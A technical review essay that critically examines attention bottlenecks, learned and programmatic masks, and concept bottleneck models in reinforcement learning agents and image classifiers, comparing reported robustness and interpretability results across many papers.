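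Next they replaced the grass with a video of a cat. The selected patches moved to the cat's white belly, and the car stopped. The same thing happened with footage from a fighting game. Unlike the blob, the video changed which patches were selected, so the controller had little to act on besides patches of the video.

They also replaced the grass with random noise. The agent that had evolved on grass scored −58 ± 12, which corresponds to covering about 4% of the track in a full run of 1,000 steps. They then evolved new agents from scratch in the noisy game, varying the number of selected patches.

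| Patches selected | Score with noise background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

All three agents selected noise and never the road. The ten-patch agent seems to have steered by where the noise was. Tang and colleagues had thought that fewer patches might make the selector choose the road, but the five-patch agent also chose noise and scored lower. This counts against the idea that narrowing a bottleneck pushes a model towards the relevant part of the input. Evolution rewards any selection from which the controller can drive, and the edge of the noise marks the edge of the road. More patches presumably give the controller a better outline of the road.

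Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the modifications in the tests where the agent did well "are catered to attention-based methods". They also write that they did not alter the objects of interest, and that their agent might do as badly as other methods or worse if they had. They chose modifications that leave the core task intact and hide no critical information, which is reasonable for a test of distraction. But the noise and the videos also meet these criteria, since the road is still fully visible. The tables above therefore cover only the milder distractions, and the agent's results with distractors in general are much more mixed than those in the tables.

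### Did the hard selection make the difference?

Even for the milder changes, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. The patch agent differs from the PPO agent in its hard selection, its size, its training method and its use of positions instead of image features. The genetic algorithm agent is a more useful baseline because all its parts were also evolved together, and its drops in score suggest that evolution alone doesn't produce robustness. But its network is about 1,300 times as large as the patch agent's, and it scored lower before the changes.

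The most direct control would replace the hard selection of the top ten patches with a soft one and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. Spatial softmax does nearly this. It gives the controller several weighted average positions, each computed over the whole image. Tang and colleagues mention it as conceptually similar to their approach but did not test it. They also did not test random patches, a network of 3,667 parameters without any selection, or different numbers of patches under the milder changes. The standard deviations come from repeated runs of a single trained agent, so it's unclear whether a second agent, evolved from a different random start, would be equally robust. I expect some of these controls would take little compute because the agent is so small.

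In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) come closest to a controlled comparison, because they kept the hard selector and changed what comes before it. They tested each agent on CarRacing with four pictures in place of the grass.

| Agent | Grass | Fighting game | Mount Fuji | Woodblock print | "DS" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch agent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
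| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand with hard selector | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron with hard selector | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

NetRand passes the image through a layer whose weights change at random during training, so the rest of the network learns not to depend on exact colours and textures. It never learned to drive well, but it beat the patch agent on all four pictures without a hard selector. Adding the selector nearly doubled NetRand's score on grass and raised it on three of the four pictures. On this evidence, hard selection helps with driving but by itself gives almost no protection against a new background. That protection has to come from whatever computes the features that the selector ranks.

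Tang and Ha's AttentionNeuron layer cuts the screen into 256 patches and processes each with an identical small module. Soft attention then mixes the results into 1,024 codes so that shuffling the patches doesn't change the output. The layer is an unusual match for a hard bottleneck because the selector picks ten of these codes instead of ten patches. Tang and Ha suspect that the layer removes irrelevant information before the selection, but it also converts the image to greyscale and compares successive frames, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

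The more robust agent is harder to inspect. Every code can draw on every patch, so the ten selected codes no longer identify a small part of the screen. Tang and Ha still highlight patches, but they now use the soft layer and mark the patch with the largest weight for each code, which gives 10 to 20 distinct patches per frame. The result looks like the original agent's picture, but unmarked patches can now affect what the controller receives.

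In a small experiment in the same paper, an agent resisted distractors without hard selection. The task was to swing up and balance a pole. An agent with the soft layer scored 472 with its five normal inputs and 461 when Tang and Ha added five channels of noise, while an ordinary network fell from 593 to 137. The comparison somewhat favors the soft layer, because the ordinary network had trained with useful copies of the inputs in those five channels, and Tang and Ha rescaled the soft layer's output by hand to allow for the extra inputs. A follow-up, *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025), aims to make this kind of layer learn faster.

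### Regions instead of patches

Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, kept the hard selector but had it choose among proto-objects instead of image patches. Their agent reduces each frame to at most eight colours and treats each connected area of one colour as a region, or proto-object. It describes each region with eleven numbers, including its colour, area and position, and ranks the regions by votes as before. In the main version, the controller receives only the centre of the top region, which is two numbers per frame instead of twenty. The agent has 1,406 parameters.

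They also reran the patch agent. Both designs used half the population, half the generations and half the runs per candidate, or an eighth of the original amount of play. The scores below are averages over 400 new runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Patch agent, ten patches | 889 ± 6 | 959 ± 59 |
| Region agent, one region | 910 ± 1 | 931 ± 57 |
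| Region agent, ten regions | – | 1,193 ± 75 |

This partly replicates the original results. The patch agent again learned both games, although it fell just short of 900 in CarRacing. With one region, the new agent did significantly better in CarRacing and about equally well in DoomTakeCover, so a much tighter bottleneck did not visibly hurt performance in either game when the items were well chosen.

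The result for ten regions is harder to interpret. Pinto and Tavares suggest that one region was too few for DoomTakeCover, where several things matter at once. But the ten-region agent also had larger keys and queries and a wider image filter, with 2,671 parameters in all, so the number of regions isn't the only difference. The paper also reports an average of only 10.7 regions per frame in this game. If that average holds for the ten-region agent, which has the best score in the table, its selector let nearly every region through.

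Pinto and Tavares did not test their agent with altered scenery, and it might not do well with a new background. In CarRacing, it selects the smaller area of grass on the screen, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. Replacing the grass with a video would break that area into many regions or merge it with others.

### The private agreement between selector and controller

A controller that receives only coordinates needs some other way to identify what is at those positions. Pinto and Tavares explain this by an implicit "agreement" between the selector and the controller, which arises because they evolve together. If the selector always picks the same kind of region, such as grass, the controller can treat every position as the position of grass. If it picks several kinds, their ranking can identify them, for example if grass always comes first and road second. Otherwise the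 controller can only rely on where things usually appear on the screen.

The agreement helps explain why the patch agent failed so completely with the cat video. Its controller had evolved with a selector that mostly picked the edges of the road. When the selector picked the cat instead, the controller received ten positions in the usual format, with no sign that they now marked something else. A controller that also received the contents of the patches might have detected the difference.

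It also makes learning harder. Once the controller has adapted to one way of selecting, switching to a better one at first makes the agent worse, because the controller responds wrongly to the new positions. Pinto and Tavares found that their agents tended to get stuck for this reason. In CarRacing, the agent settled on the smaller area of grass early in evolution and never changed, while its division of the image into regions kept developing. They suspect that CMA-ES is too greedy for such agents and suggest an algorithm that can maintain several strategies in parallel. The same problem might have kept the patch agents selecting the noise, though nobody has tested this.

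For an auditor, the agreement means that a highlighted patch is only part of the explanation. It shows what the selector picked, but not how the controller responds to that position, which depends on 2,483 weights.

DoomTakeCover provides the best example. In the frames Tang and colleagues show, the patch agent highlights fireballs and monsters, and it ranks patches with fire highest. The natural interpretation is that it sees the fireballs coming and dodges them. It also highlights the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially its central portrait, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses this as a fixed point for judging distances. Neither interpretation is based on an experiment on the controller.

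Pinto and Tavares's one-region agent plays the same game without any information about fireballs, because its first stage reduces the frame to eight colours and erases them. The agent selects the monster furthest to the right and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at where the agent is when they fire, and it has moved away by the time the fireball arrives. Its score of 931 is statistically indistinguishable from the patch agent's 959.

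Pinto and Tavares therefore suggested that the patch agent might also be moving to a rhythm and ignoring the positions of the fireballs it selects. Equal scores are weak evidence for this hypothesis, since different strategies can score equally well. Tang and colleagues observed that their agent dodges differently near the corner of the room, which suggests that it responds to at least some of what it selects. A researcher could easily settle the question by replacing the fireballs' coordinates with those from another run, leaving the other coordinates alone, and seeing whether the agent dies sooner.

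## Agents trained by gradient descent with attention, masks or concept layers

The experiments on evolved agents left it unclear whether robustness comes from hard selection, from masking of any kind, or from how the selector is trained. These explanations are easier to separate with gradient descent, because researchers can add a mask to a standard agent without changing the rest. But a top-k selector gets no useful gradient, so the learned masks in the main experiments are soft, and a fixed program draws the hard ones.

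### A soft bottleneck on Atari

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues trained an agent with soft attention on 57 Atari games. A convolutional network with memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations, each with a key and a value. The controller produces four queries, and each returns one weighted average over all 540 locations, a vector of 184 numbers. The queries depend on the controller's state after the previous frame, not on the current frame.

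The agent's median score was 407%, against 284% for a deeper network without attention, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human reference player scores 100%. But the attention agent was ahead in 26 games, behind in 26 and level in five, and it almost completely failed at some games that the other network played well, such as Tennis (0.7% against 307%). The two networks also differ in depth and memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

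A second experiment changed only the source of the queries, replacing the controller's queries with fixed ones. The median score over seven games fell from 541% to 275%, although the bottleneck was just as narrow. Seaquest was an exception, with a score of 1,436% for the fixed queries and 28% for the controller's.

The attention maps mostly highlighted the player, enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention also extended ahead of the player along possible paths through the maze. In Space Invaders, the agent kept spots of attention on either side of its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one. Mott and colleagues call these spots tripwires. To test whether the faint parts of the maps mattered, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. In four games the agent kept between 88% and 116% of its score, with wide margins of error. Making trained soft attention harder therefore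 had little effect on scores, at least in ordinary games. The test did not include distractors, which would be most likely to reveal a difference.

Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest image, which was the closest they came to testing a distractor. The agent turned and fired at the fish, and when it survived, turned back and fired again. They count this as successful generalisation because the agent had never seen a fish there. But the fish was not part of the game, so the agent wasted its shots, much as AttentionAgent followed the fake lane.

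### Learning to mask a changing background

*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) provides a standard test of distraction. It varies the colours, camera position and background in tasks where an agent must learn to move a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker. The changes range from barely noticeable to severe.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, used it to test a mask that they added to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Like the world model that Tang and colleagues tested, DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing whole frames. TaskSense divides each 64 by 64 image into an 8 by 8 grid and computes a weight $\theta_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every cell, using only the agent's memory of earlier frames. During training it multiplies each cell's pixels by a random number drawn around that weight. Afterwards it uses the weight itself,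 so the mask dims parts of the image but never removes them. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{dyn}} + L_{\text{rec}} + \frac{0.1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\theta_{ij} + \lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms come from DreamerV3, except that the agent reconstructs only the masked image. The third penalises bright cells and by itself would favour a black screen. The fourth prevents this by training a small network to predict which action $a$ the agent took from the change between two frames, which Islam and Huber call inverse dynamics. The agent's own limbs are useful for this prediction, unlike the background.

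| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

Both agents had the same settings, 500,000 training steps and five training runs per task, so this is a fair comparison of the complete agents. Nearly all of the gain under distraction comes from Cheetah Run and the two harder walker tasks. On the plain tasks, TaskSense scored 35% lower than DreamerV3 on Walker Run and 15% lower on Cheetah Run, although Islam and Huber write that it "matches" DreamerV3 there.

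Islam and Huber then tested the design with parts removed on two distracting tasks, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run. Without inverse dynamics, scores dropped substantially and the mask became diffuse instead of settling on the cheetah's legs, so a mask alone is not enough. Scores also fell a lot when they trained with the weights directly instead of random masks. They think random masks help by showing the agent many partial views of the same scene, much like data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of images. They did not test DreamerV3 with inverse dynamics and no mask, so inverse dynamics alone may account for much of the gain.

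Inverse dynamics may also miss what matters for the agent's reward, as Islam and Huber acknowledge, because it selects for what predicts the agent's actions. The fireballs in DoomTakeCover, for example, move independently of the agent, so this signal would do little to train a mask to keep them visible.

### Attacks and data augmentation

Training mattered just as much in *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022), which used attention to defend an agent against an attacker. The attacker knows the agent's network and adds small changes to every frame, calculated to change the agent's action. *BARReL* adds a soft attention module after the first layer of a standard Atari agent. A recovery step then multiplies that layer's output by the module's output, to suppress regions with low attention. The attention maps were generally unsuitable for this unless the agent had also been attacked during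 training, on every tenth frame.

| Game | No attack | Attack | Attack with recovery | Attack, best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 97 ± 38 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 6.8 | 0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,826 ± 47 | 253 ± 131 | 687 ± 242 | 504 ± 158 |
| Space Invaders | 735 ± 277 | 42 ± 22 | 170 ± 108 | 167 ± 75 |

The first three columns of scores use the same trained network, so the recovery step did help. But the agent still scored far below normal, and in Space Invaders it did no better than an ordinary network trained on attacks. Each score averages only ten games. The attacker also did not know about the recovery step, and Bykovets and colleagues note that an attacker who did would be a harder test.

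Data augmentation can make agents more robust without any bottleneck, as it did for NetRand. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) combined augmentation with a mask. A small network dims pixels before the rest of the agent receives them, and it learns from the agent's errors in predicting future reward. This network adds only about 0.2% more parameters and can be attached to SVEA, a method that relies on augmentation alone, so SVEA by itself is a nearly matched control. They describe their results as better than or competitive with the best earlier methods, including SVEA. The mask seems to add something to augmentation, but not on every task.

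Grooten and colleagues also credit augmentation for the learned mask. An irrelevant pixel changes from one altered copy to the next while the right prediction stays the same, so the masker can reduce the error by dimming that pixel. Their formal argument for masking is weaker. They define a distraction as a pixel whose value could change without affecting the best action or the expected reward, and conclude that an agent can safely mask such pixels, but this holds only for one pixel at a time. Changing any single pixel of the ball in Pong leaves the best action unchanged, so each one counts as a distraction, yet masking them all would hide the ball.

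Islam and Huber compared TaskSense only with DreamerV3, so it is hard to say whether it improves on augmentation. They also changed the benchmark by keeping the camera and body colours fixed and showing a new background image at every step, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

### Masks drawn by a fixed program

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of masking itself in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They trained agents on 12 Atari games with PPO and changed only the form of the input. A program finds the objects in each frame, and the "object mask" blacks out everything outside their bounding boxes. The "binary mask" also fills the boxes with white, which removes colour and detail. "Planes" give each class of object its own binary image. This is hard attention, but reward does not influence what the program selects.

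Every agent was trained on 40 million frames of the original games in three separate runs. The table gives scores before and after a change to the game.

| Change | Ordinary pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new colours for both boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
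| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

As the theory predicts, the masks protected the agents against changes in whatever the masks deleted, but against few other changes. In Freeway, deleting the background did not help the agents handle black cars, but deleting the cars' colour did. No mask helped when the cars stopped, even though stopped cars make the road trivial to cross.

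The last two rows show how using a program to identify objects can go wrong. The masks treat the river in River Raid as background, so they delete its banks. This doesn't hurt scores in the original game, apparently because the agent can learn the river's course by playing. On a new course, the masked agents lost about 65% of their score and the ordinary agent lost 15%. In Amidar, changing the enemies to pigs barely affected the ordinary agent, but the agent with planes lost most of its score, presumably because the enemies no longer appeared in the plane where it had learned to expect them.

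### Concept layers and the shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the image with named concepts. In their agents, called SCoBots, an extractor first lists the objects in the last two frames with properties such as class, position and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these to pick the action. In the game Skiing, for instance, one rule is to steer right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Since gradient descent can't train a tree directly, the researchers first trained a small neural network on the relations and then fitted a tree to imitate it.

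They also trained "guided" SCoBots, for which a person removes concepts that seem irrelevant and, in some games, adds rewards. The table compares both kinds of SCoBot with ordinary deep agents also trained for 20 million frames. The last column adds agents that Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained for 200 million frames in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

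| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent, 20 million | Deep agent, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,588 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 67 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 99 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,525 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,836 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | – |
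| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | – |

At 20 million frames, the concept layers barely reduce performance, and Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform on par with deep agents. However, the deep agents improved greatly with more training in Asterix and Kangaroo, and nobody has shown that SCoBots would improve as much. Even at 20 million frames, the comparison isn't fully matched, because the SCoBots had a higher initial learning rate and an extractor that had already handled vision for them. The guided agent's large gain in Skiing reflects an added reward for speed and for approaching the flags, which the deep agent did not receive.

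The decision tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal how much the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

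Delfosse and colleagues repaired the fault by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. This is a success for auditability, because a person found the fault by reading the rule and fixed it with one edit. But the bottleneck itself did not prevent the shortcut, because the position of the opponent's paddle indicates where the ball is in this game. This isn't leakage, since the entry for the paddle contained only its true position.

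Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues dispute that Pong needs named concepts. In their version of the test, the opponent freezes after returning the ball. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and all their agents scored 21 in the normal game.

| Input | Frozen opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4 | – |
| Object mask | 20 | 21 |
| Binary mask | 11 | 21 |
| Planes | 12 | 21 |
| List of object properties | −21 | −21 |

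The agent with the list did worst, which confirms that naming the objects doesn't stop an agent from relying on the wrong one. The good results with masks are harder to explain, because the masks leave the opponent visible and delete very little, as Pong's background is almost plain. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that masked images and a convolutional network's bias towards nearby things together lead the agent to focus on the ball because it touches the agent's paddle. The learning algorithm may matter as much as the mask, since an agent trained on ordinary pixels with another algorithm, C51, scored 18 against the frozen opponent. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action, as Atari tests usually do, the C51 agent's score fell to 1 and the object-mask agent's to 12.

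### What the extractor misses

SCoBots and the masked agents both get their objects from OCAtari, a program that reads the game's memory instead of analyzing the screen image. It is almost never wrong about the objects it covers. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of objects at random and shifted positions by a few pixels. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. These agents used neural networks instead of decision trees, so the test doesn't show how well the inspectable version handles such errors. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, because an object missing from one frame usually reappears in the next. An extractor with no category for riverbanks misses them in every frame, and the agent's list of concepts wouldn't reveal the omission. Delfosse and colleagues say their concepts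 don't yet cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

Hidden information is less of a concern here than in concept classifiers that learn their concepts and their task together. The extractor isn't trained on reward, so it can't learn to encode extra information in an object's coordinates, as it could if it were trained along with the agent.

The list of relations also limits what the agent can do. Without it, decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. Neural networks did worse only in Seaquest, because a network can compute distances itself.

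Blüml, Tatai and colleagues retested SCoBots alongside masked and ordinary agents on altered games, most of them easier than the originals. About 130 people tried one altered game each, and average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Every type of agent got worse overall. In Kangaroo, ordinary PPO agents went from 13,525 points to zero when the monkeys and their coconuts were removed. SCoBots declined least, by about 20% overall. They coped well with new colours but often failed when the rules or the behaviour of objects changed. The agents' training differed too much to credit the bottleneck with the whole advantage. The masked agents, for example, had a fifth as much training as the ordinary agents. IMPALA, an ordinary pixel agent with a more complex network, still beat the human expert level on average in the altered games, though it lost more than half its score in ten of the 15.

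Some newer agents address gaps in the concept list by adding a path that bypasses it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues describe a 2025 agent by Hikaru Shindo and colleagues in which a language model proposes the concepts and a neural policy works alongside the symbolic one. If such an agent learned the shortcut in Pong, deleting the opponent from its concepts might not remove the shortcut, because the neural policy could still use the opponent's position.

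## Concept bottlenecks in classifiers and language models: accuracy, correction and shifted data

SCoBots got their objects from a program that was almost never wrong. A concept model for photographs or x-rays has to learn to recognise its concepts, and it makes mistakes that a person may want to correct. Most later work builds on Koh and colleagues' experiments on accuracy, correction and changed backgrounds.

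### Three ways to train a concept model

They used 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. Radiologists had rated the x-rays for the ten clinical features and graded them on a four-level scale, and the photographs were labelled with the 112 attributes. As before, $g$ is the concept network and $f$ is the predictor. The true concepts are $c$, the error on the concepts is $L_C$ and the error on the answer is $L_Y$.

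| Scheme | What $g$ minimises | What $f$ minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(c), y)$ |
| Sequential | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ already fixed |
| Joint | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ | the same sum, at the same time |

In the independent scheme, $f$ learns from true concepts and receives predicted concepts only when the model is used. In the sequential scheme, $f$ learns from predicted concepts, so it can adapt to their errors. In the joint scheme, the predicted concepts can also change during training to improve the answer, and $\lambda$ controls how much they can change. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the joint scheme approaches the sequential one.

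| Model | Knees: error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But radiologists use these features to decide the grade, so the task suits a concept model unusually well. On birds, the fairest comparison is with the last row, because that network learned from the same attribute labels without having to pass all its information through them. The bottleneck models were between 4 and 8 percentage points less accurate than that network.

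The joint model came closest to matching the ordinary networks on birds, but its training allows the most leakage. In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga varied the length of the bird attribute list and found that short lists hurt independent models more than models that leak.

### Correcting a bird

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo with its bill in shadow, and a model with three attributes gives "black bill" a probability of 0.7, "yellow bill" 0.2 and "white breast" 0.9. For each species, $f$ computes a score as a weighted sum of these three numbers, and a softmax turns the scores into species probabilities.

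| Species | Weights (black bill, yellow bill, white breast) | Score | Probability | Score after correction | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-billed cuckoo | 4, 0, 1 | 3.7 | 86% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Yellow-billed cuckoo | 0, 4, 1 | 1.7 | 12% | 4.9 | 98% |
| American crow | 4, 0, −3 | 0.1 | 2% | −2.7 | under 1% |

A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is yellow doesn't need to know the species to correct the model. She sets "yellow bill" to 1 and "black bill" to 0, and the model changes its answer to the correct cuckoo species. If she had corrected the breast concept instead, both cuckoos' scores would have risen by 0.1 and the answer would have stayed wrong.

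Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a program that looked up the true values. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten features cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the program corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after it had corrected several groups. The program picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

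Independent models gained the most from corrections, because their $f$ had learned from true concept values. The joint models gained less, and one knee model with a very low $\lambda$ got slightly worse after corrections. A developer who picks the model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore pick one that gains little from corrections. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer, but could not explain why.

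They acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic. They cleaned the attribute labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. This gives each species one fixed list of attributes, and the full list identifies the species. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained a classifier on the true attributes alone, without images, and it named the species correctly every time. So a simulated expert who corrects all the attributes is in effect telling the model the species.

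### Wider channels for short lists

Later designs recover accuracy by letting more information through. A concept embedding model, or CEM, represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. It computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

$$\hat c_i = p_i\, c_i^+(x) + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^-(x)$$

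A bird model with 16 numbers per concept passes on 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Setting $p_i$ to 1 or 0 as a correction selects the vector that $f$ receives, but the image still determines that vector's contents. A hybrid model keeps one number per concept and adds a bypass, which in the 2025 experiments usually consisted of 50 numbers without assigned meanings.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these designs using full and shortened attribute lists. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 200 bird species and on 50 kinds of animal.

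| Model | Birds, all 112 attributes | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all 85 attributes | Animals, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Plain concept model | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Hybrid | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |

The plain model, a soft one trained jointly, lost 11 to 15 points of accuracy when the concept list was short. The wider designs lost almost nothing, which is good for users but makes the models harder to audit. If a hybrid model classifies animals as well with a tenth of the attributes as with all of them, most of the information it needs must reach $f$ outside the named entries. The wider designs also beat the ordinary network on birds, but this result means less given that Koh and colleagues' ordinary network reached 82.5% accuracy on the same species.

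Other designs avoid manual labelling. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free concept models, which take concept names from a language model and score each image against them with CLIP or a similar network. These models need no bypass, but Wang and Paschke found that even random phrases can work if the list is long enough. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to do worse than ordinary networks in tests by the models' own developers.

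A post-hoc concept model is built from an already trained network by finding a direction in the network's internal representation that matches each concept. In the 2025 experiments, a post-hoc model classified 69% of the birds correctly, almost as many as the plain concept model. But its concept scores were too unreliable to be useful, unlike the plain model's. They ranked a bird with an attribute above a bird without it only 63% of the time, compared with 90% for the plain model and 50% for guessing.

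### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background; all robins might appear against the sky, for example. At test time, they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the three kinds of concept bottleneck model misclassified between 48% and 50%.

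This is a real advantage, but the model still misidentifies half the birds, so it is hardly robust. The backgrounds also made the concept network less accurate. It got about eight of the 112 attributes wrong per bird, compared with fewer than four on the original photographs. The test, which Koh and colleagues call a toy experiment, left out the ordinary network that also predicts the concepts, so the gain could come from the attribute labels rather than the bottleneck.

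### Leakage poisoning

The extra information that helps on familiar images can make corrections fail on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They trained models on clean photographs, then changed up to a tenth of the colour values in each test image to the maximum or zero. A person can still make out a bird through the speckle, and so could correct the attributes the model predicts. The table shows accuracy in per cent on birds with a quarter of the attributes.

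| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept model | 56.5 | 79.6 | 5.4 | 79.6 |
| Hybrid | 72.1 | 87.5 | 4.8 | 24.3 |
| CEM | 74.4 | 92.1 | 6.8 | 44.6 |
| MixCEM | 74.6 | 96.6 | 11.6 | 90.4 |
| Classifier with only the true attributes | 0.5 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 87.6 |

The CEM beats the plain model on clean images, with or without corrections, but falls 35 points behind on noisy images when every attribute is corrected. The gap is larger on the animal data, even though the full list of 85 attributes is enough to identify each animal. With all 85 corrected on noisy images, the plain model reaches 99.5% accuracy and the CEM 44.8%.

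The cause is what a correction replaces. In the plain model, it overwrites the entry with a constant, so once a person has corrected every entry, nothing from the image remains and the two "all corrected" figures are identical. In a CEM, the correction selects a vector that the network computed from the noisy image. In a hybrid model, corrections leave the 50 extra numbers unchanged. In both cases, $f$ receives values unlike any it received in training.

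Without corrections, the accuracy of all these models on noisy images fell below 12%, because the noise disrupts the concept network before the bottleneck has any effect. The plain model's 79.6% reflects the corrected attributes alone, and a person who could supply all of them would hardly need the image model. With 40% of the attribute groups corrected, a more realistic amount of help, the plain model reached 23% on noisy images, the CEM 18% and MixCEM 41%.

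MixCEM is the remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose. It splits each concept vector into a constant part $\bar c_i$, the same for every image, and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

$H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, a measure of its uncertainty. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the image-dependent part vanishes. At 0.95, the entropy is 0.29, so 71% of that part remains. The gate works because concept predictions became more uncertain on noisy images. During training, the model also randomly drops the image-dependent parts, and an additional loss term trains it to predict the answer from the constants alone.

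The gate relies on the model's own uncertainty, so it would stay open on an unfamiliar image that leaves the concept network confident and wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention a different failure, in which the image is so degraded that the expert can't recognise the concept either and so can't correct it. Training also matters apart from the gate, since a CEM trained to respond to corrections reached 78% accuracy on the noisy bird images when every concept was corrected.

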